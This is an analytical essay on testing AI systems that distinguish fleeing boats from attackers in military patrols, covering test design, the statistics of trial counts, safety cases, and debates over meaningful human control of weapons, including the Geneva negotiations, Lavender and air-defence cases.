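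Some people reject this kind of calculation because it assigns a value to lives. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position in 2006, when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state may not use innocent passengers as mere objects to save others.

A defender of the calculation can reply that every threshold implies a weighting of the two errors, even if nobody writes it down. A force that shoots only when it is at least 90% sure behaves as if a wrongful killing were nine times as bad as a missed attack. That arithmetic is correct, but a fixed threshold stays at 90% however terrible the feared attack may be, whereas the calculation lets the required probability fall towards zero as *m*, the weight given to a missed attack, grows.

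In the example, if a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as destroying a harmless boat, the threshold for shooting is 0.1%, which is below the base rate of 0.2%. The formula would then give the absurd result that all 10,000 vessels should be destroyed, even without a system to flag any of them. The law therefore has to come first. The formula can then help a crew choose among the responses that remain lawful, such as watching, hailing or sending an aircraft for a closer look.

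## Designing a test of evasion against threat

A reviewer learns something from a test only if a bad system would fail it. The supplier's test in the earlier example missed the system's main fault because it included no evaders. A better test compares people who are fleeing with attackers who look the same as them for as long as possible.

### The claim and its setting

Testers begin by writing down a claim that the results could contradict. Many military requirements do not allow this. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that requirements are often too broad, subjective or untestable. "The system supports timely recognition of hostile actors" would be one of these, because no result could show it to be false. A testable claim for the patrol might be that, in daylight off a named stretch of coast, the system marks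 as threats

- at most 2% of small boats whose crews are only trying to get away,
- at most 0.1% of ordinary small boats, and
- at least 90% of attackers, a minute or more before they can open fire.

The deadline matters because a correct label is useless if it arrives only as the shooting starts. The percentages depend on how the crew will use the alerts. With the earlier mix of 20 threats, 480 evaders and 9,500 ordinary vessels, a system that just met this claim would raise 18 correct alerts and about 19 false ones, so about half its alerts would be wrong. If that is too many for the planned response, the claim has to be stricter.

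The claim also has to name a setting, because a system's error rate depends on its environment. Software engineers call the expected mix of inputs an operational profile. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) represents it as a list of input types, each with a probability. If type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs and the system gets a fraction *f*ᵢ of that type wrong, the overall error rate is the sum of the products *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. Suppose a system flags 40% of evaders as threats and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 0.4% when evaders are 1% of the traffic and 10% when they are 25%.

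Finally, the claim should specify a fixed version of the software. Lundgren and Wood write that a weapon that keeps learning in the field almost certainly cannot be adequately tested, because its program may have changed since the test.

### Matched pairs

Testers cannot try every input, so they usually sort inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour and try a few from each. This fails when cases in the same class differ in an important way. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, give the example of planning software that proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and pulling away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both under "unit reassignment" and checks only the first will miss the dangerous one. A class called "small boat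 turns sharply and speeds up" would hide the difference between evasion and threat in the same way.

A matched pair consists of two scenarios with the same type of boat, starting position, weather, light and surrounding traffic. In both, the patrol acts the same way, and the boat turns away and speeds up. The scenarios then reach a branch point, where one boat keeps running and the other attacks. In a simulation, the sensor records can be identical up to that point. At sea, testers can get close to this by not telling the crew in advance which scenario they are in. The crew follows a common plan until a radio message, chosen by coin toss, tells them to flee or to mount a mock attack.

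The system passes a pair only if it labels both endings correctly. A program that labels every ending a threat gets half of the individual scenarios right but passes none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random passes about a quarter of them.

The testers can also check the system's output before the branch point. Nothing in the records separates the two boats then, so the system should report that it cannot tell evasion from threat. If it labels them differently and is usually right, the testers should suspect a leak. Perhaps the simulator draws attacking boats slightly differently, or the crews have found out what they will be asked to do.

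Staged pairs also avoid the incorrect labels in past records, since the testers chose the endings themselves. But a hired crew knows nobody will shoot at it, so it may not move like frightened people. Testers can check this by comparing the staged tracks with recorded tracks of crews who turned away from real patrols and whom officers later found to be harmless. If a statistician can easily tell the two apart, a good result on the staged tracks is weak evidence that the system would do well in real encounters.

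### The pass mark and the number of trials

Suppose a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because even a poor system sometimes has a lucky run. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, sets this chance equal to 5% to find the 95% upper bound:

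(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. To show an error rate below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without an error (299 by the exact formula). For 0.1%, they need about 3,000 (2,995). With one error, they need 473 trials to support the 1% claim, and with two they need 628.

Applied to the patrol's claim, the same method gives this plan, with 95% confidence for each row taken separately.

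| Group | Claim | Trials | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders | At most 2% flagged | 149 | 0 |
| Attackers | At most 10% missed or flagged too late | 149 | 8 |
| Ordinary boats | At most 0.1% flagged | 2,995 | 0 |

The first two rows together need 149 matched pairs, which a navy could stage in a few months. The third row needs many more trials, but ordinary traffic supplies them, so the navy doesn't have to stage them.

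Testers have to settle the whole plan before they see any results. In an ASTM standard on reliability tests, the requirement and the confidence level come first and determine the sample size and the permitted number of failures. If testers change the plan partway through, the test may no longer meet its stated confidence level. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no errors permitted, see one error, and extend the test to 473 trials with one error permitted. Either plan, if chosen at the start, would give a system with a true error rate of 1% about a 5% chance of passing. Switching plans gives the system a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance to about 7.6%.

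A strict pass mark also fails some good systems. SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a defence reliability manual, describes a risk to the customer, who may accept bad equipment, and a risk to the supplier, whose good equipment may fail. Removing both would take an infinitely long test. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% requirement, has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no errors in 299 trials. If the test allows one error in 473 trials, the chance of failing drops to 8%. The supplier can therefore fairly ask for the longer test, as long as it does so before testing begins.

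### Keeping the scenarios secret

An independent team should write and run the scenarios. The developer needs to know the claim being tested, the setting and the definition of a threat, but should not know the scenarios. If it does, it can tune the software to those cases, perhaps without meaning to, and the results will be a poor guide to how the software handles new ones.

A developer who learns which scenarios the system failed can fix those failures without improving much else, so a second attempt needs new scenarios. Even with new scenarios, repeated attempts raise the chance that a system passes by luck. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test on a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A reviewer should therefore ask how many times the supplier has attempted the test.

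### Reporting evaders separately

A test can produce a good overall result even if it includes too few evaders. If a system makes no errors on 2,970 ordinary boats and 30 evaders, the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.1%, but the bound for evaders alone is 9.5% because only 30 were tested. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies the 3/*n* rule to subgroups such as age groups in the same way. A drug that harmed nobody in a large trial may still be dangerous for the elderly if few of them took part.

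Evaders also differ from one another. Smugglers may follow a planned route in fast boats, while a frightened family may turn back at once in whatever boat it has. Testers need separate trials to support a claim about each group, and reviewers should at least see how many trials each group had.

### Why simulated trials count for less

A simulator can easily run 3,000 trials overnight, but the 3/*n* rule holds only for independent trials drawn from the conditions of real use, and simulated trials seldom meet either requirement.

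Suppose testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times with slightly different waves. They have 300 runs, but if the system handles one run of a scenario correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 too. If all the runs of a scenario always came out the same way, there would be only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26%, not 1%. For partial dependence, statisticians use a correction. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation *r* between them, *n* runs are worth roughly

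*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19. More scenarios would help far more than more runs.

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and can keep a memory between tasks, make testing harder. Richard and colleagues point out that an early variation in an agent's run affects every later step, and that an agent with a memory may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it. An agent may also select its own inputs. In one of their scenarios, software that monitors shipping selects which sensors to use, so changing the test conditions also changes the data it receives, and testers cannot easily tell which change caused a different result. Most programs that classify tracks are simpler than agents, but a large system may include both.

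An unrepresentative test is harder to correct, because testers have no formula for finding what the simulator leaves out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two explanations, other than reliability, for a long run without failures. The inputs may all have been easy, or the program that generates them may never produce the kind on which the system fails. A few failures can make the assessor more confident, partly because they show that the test can reach difficult cases. Testers can check in advance whether it does so by running a deliberately crude program, such as one that flags every boat that turns sharply, because the scenarios are too easy if that program passes.

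### Reliability and predictability

An error rate measures reliability, or how often a system fails. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes this from predictability, or knowing what the system will do in a given circumstance. A landmine that always explodes under a certain weight is reliable, but its effects are unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it or when.

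Something similar can happen with a system that flags fleeing boats. Suppose it wrongly flags only 1% of evaders as threats, but that 1% consists of every overloaded boat it meets at night. A commander who knows only the 1% figure would not know to switch the system off at sunset, and may send it to a coast where most of the traffic is overloaded boats at night.

Testers can look for such patterns by changing one condition at a time, such as the light, the load or the distance, and recording where the label changes. They can then list the error rate for each set of circumstances. This takes more trials than measuring a single average, but someone deciding whether to use the system tonight needs that detail. The list can never be complete. The ICRC notes that testers cannot try every combination of input and output, or know what share of them they have tried.

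### Opponents, unfamiliar waters and poor sensors

Random trials measure how often a system fails by chance, but an attacker does not choose an approach at random. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of approach that makes up 0.1% of all possible approaches. A test with 300 random trials has a 74% chance of missing it, while an attacker who discovers this kind of approach can use it every time.

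Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that "the adversary always gets a vote" and will try to counter American systems. Testing should therefore include a separate team that plays the attackers, watches how the system responds and changes its approach after each attempt. Since each attempt depends on the last, the 3/*n* rule does not apply. Testers should instead report how many attempts the team needed to deceive the system, what it knew at the start, and whether the same trick worked again. A second team should try to make the system flag harmless boats, because an enemy may want a patrol to fire on fishermen. If either team fails, that shows only that those people did not succeed in the time they had.

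To test performance in unfamiliar conditions, testers should keep whole settings out of the developer's data, such as one coast, one season or one type of boat. Holding back random tracks makes the test too easy, because the training data still contains other tracks of the same boats on the same days. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that models can be sensitive to small changes in input, and that testers have trouble generalising from particular results. Good performance off one coast is therefore weak evidence of good performance off another.

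Sensors can also fail, so testers can rerun the matched pairs with a blurred camera, gaps in the radar track or no transponder data. A well-designed system will abstain more often as its data get worse, and the labels it still gives will stay about as accurate as before. A system is dangerous if it keeps labelling just as many boats and is wrong more often.

The test should measure how often the system abstains when it should, using the period before the branch point in each pair, and how often it abstains when the answer is clear, such as when a boat has already been running away for ten minutes. The second measurement is needed because a system that always abstained would score perfectly on the first but be useless. Abstaining may itself be unsafe. The ICRC notes that a self-driving car can cause an accident by stopping on a busy road. A patrol that hears nothing from the system for 40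 seconds may assume that all is well, so the test should also record what appears on the screen. Studying how people react to it requires separate trials with real operators.

### Whether such testing can be enough

The sceptical argument comes from older work on software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

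*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, reaches a similar conclusion for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

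Correcting faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini found in test data from one command and control system that increasing testing almost 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

A sceptic can argue that no feasible number of trials would be enough to test for threats, because attacks are rare, attackers adapt, and the cases that matter most may be ones no tester has imagined.

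The strength of the sceptics' argument depends on the error rate required. Nobody expects an interdiction aid to be wrong only once in a billion cases, and the trials needed to show an error rate of 1% or 2% are feasible. The number of trials is a serious obstacle for a weapon that fires by itself. Suppose a force would use such a weapon for 10,000 decisions about fleeing boats each year and would accept one wrongful attack a year. Showing that error rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 20 years at four staged trials a day.

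Defenders can reply that fast simulation would shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers could verify extreme reliability in a system that rarely receives an input, if they could run each test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years would shrink to 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) adds that some software is small enough to test completely. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, and a modest 32-core computer could test them all within a day. But complete testing would be impossible for a system that recorded five 8-bit measurements a second for 20 seconds, because the number of possible tracks would have 241 digits.

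Running a simulator faster does not show that it is accurate, either. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt was now about the test equipment and the means of deciding whether each answer was correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what can be proved, since that depends on the system and the available evidence. In a test of evasion, the weak point is the simulated crews. Even a million runs only show how the system responds to frightened crews as a programmer imagined them, and real crews may behave differently.

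The defenders' better answer is to limit the conditions in which they claim a system works. If it works only in daylight, off one coast and for one type of boat, testers have fewer conditions to cover and can hold trials in that place. The ICRC, a critic of autonomous weapons, agrees that limits on task, area and time make a system's effects more predictable, but it doubts that such weapons could comply with the law except in the simplest environments.

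Defenders then combine the results in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep the document up to date until the system goes out of service. Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they found that the argument is the weak part for AI agents. A supplier can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

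For the patrol's system, the claim might be that it flags no more than 2% of evaders as threats, and the evidence would be 149 trials in which it flagged none. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that hired crews move like frightened ones, that the test coast resembles the patrol area, and that attackers will not learn to imitate evaders. The comparison with real tracks supports the first point, and a survey of local traffic could support the second. Tests against an adaptive opponent provide some evidence for the third, but their results go out of date as real opponents learn.

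A safety case can thus make a narrow claim credible, but it cannot replace missing trials. If a weapon needs an error rate of 0.01% and its makers have staged 300 clean trials, they still need the other 29,700, however well organised the safety case is. For what testing cannot establish, Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which the approval expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Approval for an interdiction aid could reasonably expire when a new smuggling route appears or local fishing changes. Such a condition would be much less adequate for a weapon, because the first sign of a change may be that the weapon has killed fishermen.

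## Telling meaningful human control from nominal approval

When testing cannot show that a system is safe enough to act alone, its supplier can offer to have a person approve each decision. This makes the system safer only if that person can catch its mistakes. An officer who sees a boat marked "threat" and has a few seconds to press a button will approve an attack on frightened fishermen as readily as on real attackers.

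### Theories of control

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control. The second premise applies to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

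Article 36 (2016), the British campaign group that coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, proposed four elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for users about the outcome they want, the technology and the context; users' ability to judge and intervene in time; and accountability. The group also warned that states could dilute human judgement by stretching what counts as "an attack". A commander who approves a single attack that lasts a week and covers a whole coast has formally approved every strike in it.

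The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a stricter theory with two conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

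Suppose a commander wants to stop attackers and spare fishermen. A program that gives both the same label does not respond to that difference, so on its own it fails the tracking condition. The condition applies to the people and the machine together, so an officer may be able to repair this, but only if the officer can examine more than the label. The tracing condition fails if the developers know that the system flags most evaders but don't tell any of its users.

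American policy avoids the word "control". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch it on. This flexibility is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it gives a reviewer no standard for failing a system until someone decides which level is appropriate.

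### The Geneva text

A group of governmental experts has debated the wording in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Pakistan had explained the two terms a few months earlier, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control is the ability to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. An officer who is certain that a boat carries fishermen but cannot stop the missile has judgement but not control.

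The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The table shows what happened to each of the five measures in the December draft.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations | No reported deletion |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Limit on the number of engagements reportedly deleted |
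| No significant change to the mission's parameters by the system without human intervention | Reportedly deleted |
| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or for it to disable itself | No reported deletion |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Limit to military objects deleted by July |

한겨레21 reported the deletions after comparing the final report with a June draft. There is some doubt about whether the provision on mission parameters was deleted. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate still referred to it in the last session before the adoption, so negotiators either removed it that evening or kept a weaker version.

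The limit to military objects would have mattered most for evasion. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it in a stricter form that covers only objects military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers for a while, or a speedboat that attackers have borrowed, may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. The stricter limit would bar autonomous weapons from attacking a civilian type of boat because of how it moved.

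The final report also reversed the main phrase to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old order suggested that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could be read as a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both words. Nigeria accepted that control could be direct or indirect but wanted the text to rule out nominal involvement.

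A requirement that such weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was also dropped. Russia, India and Israel had called some of these terms unclear, and Türkiye said that nobody could demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for this. Pakistan had the better argument, because an officer who cannot predict when a system will be wrong has little basis for overruling it.

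Nominal approval may even put a system outside the report's scope. The report covers weapons capable of engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A system that cannot fire until an officer presses a button does not obviously meet that description, however little the officer knows. The word "capable" may still include some of these systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out that, read literally, it could cover even sensors and software that might feed an autonomous weapon.

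### Questions about the person who approves

None of these wordings tells a reviewer whether the officer on a particular patrol has control. More specific questions can:

- Does the officer see evidence beyond the system's label?
- Is there time to check it?
- Can the officer refuse without penalty?
- How often do officers refuse, and are they right?

A reviewer can answer the question about evidence by listing everything on the operator's screen and crossing out whatever the program has already used. If the label came from the radar track, the reviewer crosses out a replay of that track but may keep a camera image of the deck or a note of whether anyone has signalled the boat to stop. The large display on the *Vincennes* did not show live altitude, while Maven's users can watch video.

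The time available has to cover the whole check. Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to read an alert, a minute to point a camera, two minutes to call the boat and wait for an answer, and 20 seconds to decide, for a total of three and a half minutes. If the procedure requires a decision within one minute, the officer has to decide before the boat can answer. Reviewers should time the slowest useful check under working conditions, including the delay before an order to stop takes effect.

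Officers may have formal authority to refuse an alert but take a personal risk by using it. An officer who wrongly rejects an alert leaves a record of an ignored warning, while one who wrongly approves it can blame the machine. Software can also discourage refusal, for example by requiring a form for each refusal when approval takes one click. A reviewer can ask what happened to the last few officers who refused, and whether superiors judge officers by the number of targets they approve.

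Refusal rates show whether any of this makes a difference. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are wrong and *r* the smaller share that officers refuse. Even if every refusal is correct, the share of approved alerts that are wrong is at least

(*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

In the invented patrol, 551 of 570 alerts were false, so *q* is about 97%. If the officers refuse 5% of alerts, more than 96% of the alerts they approve must still be false. These two rates are enough to show that such approval is nearly useless, without a review of individual decisions.

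A high refusal rate is not enough either. An officer who tossed a coin would refuse half the alerts, but only 3.3% of those approved would be real threats, the same share as before review. To improve on that share, officers must refuse false alarms at a higher rate than real threats. If they refuse 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real threats, they approve about 55 false alarms and 17 real threats, so 24% of approved alerts are real threats. That would be a great improvement and would make a boarding much easier to justify, but it would still be far too low to justify shooting.

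It is often hard to check whether officers decided correctly, because they seldom learn who was on the boats they let go, and a missile can destroy evidence that an approval was wrong. Records from actual use therefore need to be combined with trials in which testers know the right answer. Such trials also reveal automation bias, which officers may not notice in themselves.

### The arithmetic of tempo

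The number of targets limits how much attention each one can get. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States credits its decision-support systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. The table shows how much work reviewing that many would take, with the last two columns rounded up.

| Time for each target | Total for 1,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts | Reviewers on duty at all hours |
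|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 | 84 |

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision is consistent with every row. It would be true whether one officer glanced at all 1,000 targets in one morning or 84 people worked on them day and night.

Rapid targeting does not prove that nobody is really checking, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. At the pace shown in the table, 63 people across a day's shifts could have checked every target for 30 minutes each, and a large armed force can easily find that many. The reviewer has to find out whether anyone assigned those people, and whether they had the knowledge and authority to reject a target. If only three commanders could approve a strike, and one was on duty at any time, the final decision took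 86 seconds on average, however long analysts had spent on the target beforehand.

Averages also hide busy periods. Suppose 300 of the day's targets arrive within an hour. Twenty-one reviewers who take half an hour per target can clear 42 an hour, so they would need about seven hours to finish. A boat will have left by then, unlike a weapons depot. Officers will therefore be tempted to shorten the review of moving targets, whose behaviour most needs checking.

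Software can speed up the check as well. The Pentagon reported that new tools, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. If the same saving applied to the whole 30-minute check, it would take 54 seconds, and 1,000 targets would need only 15 hours. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, and that nobody has independently verified the figure. They add that the office that developed the tools shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. Finding a hospital's address faster is useful, since the address is either right or wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a man running towards the hospital is a fighter.

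More time is no guarantee either, as the eight-hour watch in Kabul showed.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said it had flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said their superiors pressed them for more targets.

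At that rate, 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or 26 shifts. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. According to the same report, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

What the officer checked was as much a problem as how long he took. Checking a target's sex could catch one type of mistake, such as when a militant's wife was now using his phone, but not if his brother was using it. It also gave the officer no evidence of whether any given man was a fighter, so even a perfectly careful officer would have approved nearly every wrongly listed man.

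The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the tool in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

The officers' and the military's accounts may both be partly true, since a rule can require an independent examination while the officers who apply it spend 20 seconds on it. But the military also denies that any system predicts who is a militant, which contradicts the officers, and outsiders cannot tell from statements alone who is right. The military has not published the times at which officers opened and approved each name, or the number they rejected. Outsiders could judge control much better from those records than from the rules.

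### Air defence operators

Air defence crews have worked with automated recommendations for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems and found that automation had turned many operators from active controllers into supervisors, with a role that was both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators often did not know how the system produced its recommendations, lacked a full picture of the situation, and had too little time to deliberate. Yet under the procedures, they were supposed to notice the rare case in which the machine was wrong.

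During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The crew had the authority to hold fire but little information or training that would have given them a reason to do so.

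Bode and Watts fear that states will treat such practices as the standard for human control. A supplier may well say that its system gives operators as much control as a Patriot crew has, and a reviewer should then ask how much control the Patriot crew had.

Their finding is an argument against relying on a last-second approver. Opponents of autonomous weapons conclude that the operator needs more information and time, while supporters conclude that states should stop pretending the operator is in control at that moment and should instead exercise control earlier.

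### Control before the weapon is used

Planners have days to study an area, decide what a weapon may attack and limit how long it operates. In the Geneva debate, Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. The ICRC wants far stricter rules, but it also said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. Russia supports human control but would let each state choose its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

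Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch view that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. They call it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, in which forces pursue targets that appear during an operation, and deeply problematic where civilians are present. Both objections apply to the boat that turns away from a patrol. The planners did not know it would be there, so they could not have judged whether its crew was frightened or hostile.

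Planners can still limit the damage by capping how many targets a weapon may engage before a person must authorise it again. With a cap of three, it can make at most three wrongful attacks before somebody looks at the results. Without a cap, the invented system would go on to attack all 551 harmless boats it had flagged. Norway asked for such a cap in Geneva for this sort of reason. The cap was reportedly deleted, although it is one of the few measures that would work even when the system cannot tell evasion from threat.

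Norway also pointed out that a decision made before activation may be enough sometimes but not always. The law of armed conflict requires constant care for civilians, which means judging again when circumstances change. Pakistan made the related point that planning diligently and in good faith is no substitute for being able to restrain the weapon afterwards, which a commander may be unable to do. These replies seem right for any weapon that meets people its planners did not expect, but they are much less persuasive for one that spends ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea.

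### When seconds count

Requiring approval for every engagement can also get people killed. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. He objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because he thought it implied constant control. Norway answered that the proposal meant only that when the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain moment, the person must be able to apply it then.

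The objection is strong for missiles. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second that a ship detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. A sailor who spends 20 of those seconds confirming what the radar already shows has lost time that could have gone to a second shot. Missiles do not flee, so the approval would also do little to prevent the system from mistaking evasion for a threat.

The argument from speed is weaker for boats. At 40 knots, a speedboat needs about four minutes to cover five kilometres. That is just enough for the three-and-a-half-minute check described above, and a boat that turns away leaves more time. So the argument works best where evasion is not an issue. It shouldn't carry over to fishing waters just because the same company sells both systems.

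Vehicles on land are a harder case. A car approaching a checkpoint at 60 kilometres per hour covers the last 100 metres in six seconds, and the sentries at Beirut had little more than that once the truck broke through the wire. An approval button would not have helped them, and an automatic gun would have relied on no better evidence of the driver's intentions. In such places, commanders have to exercise control beforehand, by placing barriers and warning signs far enough out to give the sentries time.

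### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving up "control" as the goal. They argue that the term assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They write that the human role moves from control to command as machines take on complex tasks. They draw on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander sets a mission's purpose, acceptable risk and constraints, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out.

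Mission command describes how armed forces already work better than the idea of an officer approving each shot. Few generals decide when a rifleman fires, yet they can be responsible for what he does under their orders. Commanding machines in this way could also spare people from having to approve more decisions than they can properly examine. Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that machines can meet every principle of mission command. For several, their answer is both yes and no, depending on the context.

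A system that confuses evasion with threat cannot safely be trusted with decisions on force. Mission command depends on trust, and Australian military doctrine, which the paper follows, ties trust to competence in the assigned task. A lieutenant told to protect a harbour without harming fishermen knows why the fishermen matter. If he cannot tell who is in a boat, he can hold back and report his doubt. Given the same order, the system may mark the fishermen as attackers with full confidence, because it cannot carry out the part of the order that protects them. A commander who knows this can still use it to find and follow boats, provided a person with better evidence decides what happens next. If the commander lets it fire, he cannot pass any of the responsibility down to it, whereas he could pass some to a lieutenant who had ignored his orders.

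## Testing operators and system together

A commander who lets the system find boats but leaves the decision to an officer relies on the pair, and testing each separately does not show how well they will do together. Suppose that, in 100 encounters, the system labels 90 boats correctly and the officer, working alone, would label 80 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both label 72 boats correctly and 2 incorrectly. They disagree on the other 26, of which the system gets 18 right and the officer 8.

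An officer who always knew when to believe the system would get 98 boats right. One who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would get 85, fewer than the system gets alone. One who settled every disagreement wrongly would get 72.

The result therefore depends on how the officer handles disagreement with the system. The officer may defer to it too readily (automation bias) or reject its good advice (algorithm aversion). Experimenters have found evidence of both tendencies.

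### Following wrong advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 volunteers in a laboratory and 423 online control a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The volunteer answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

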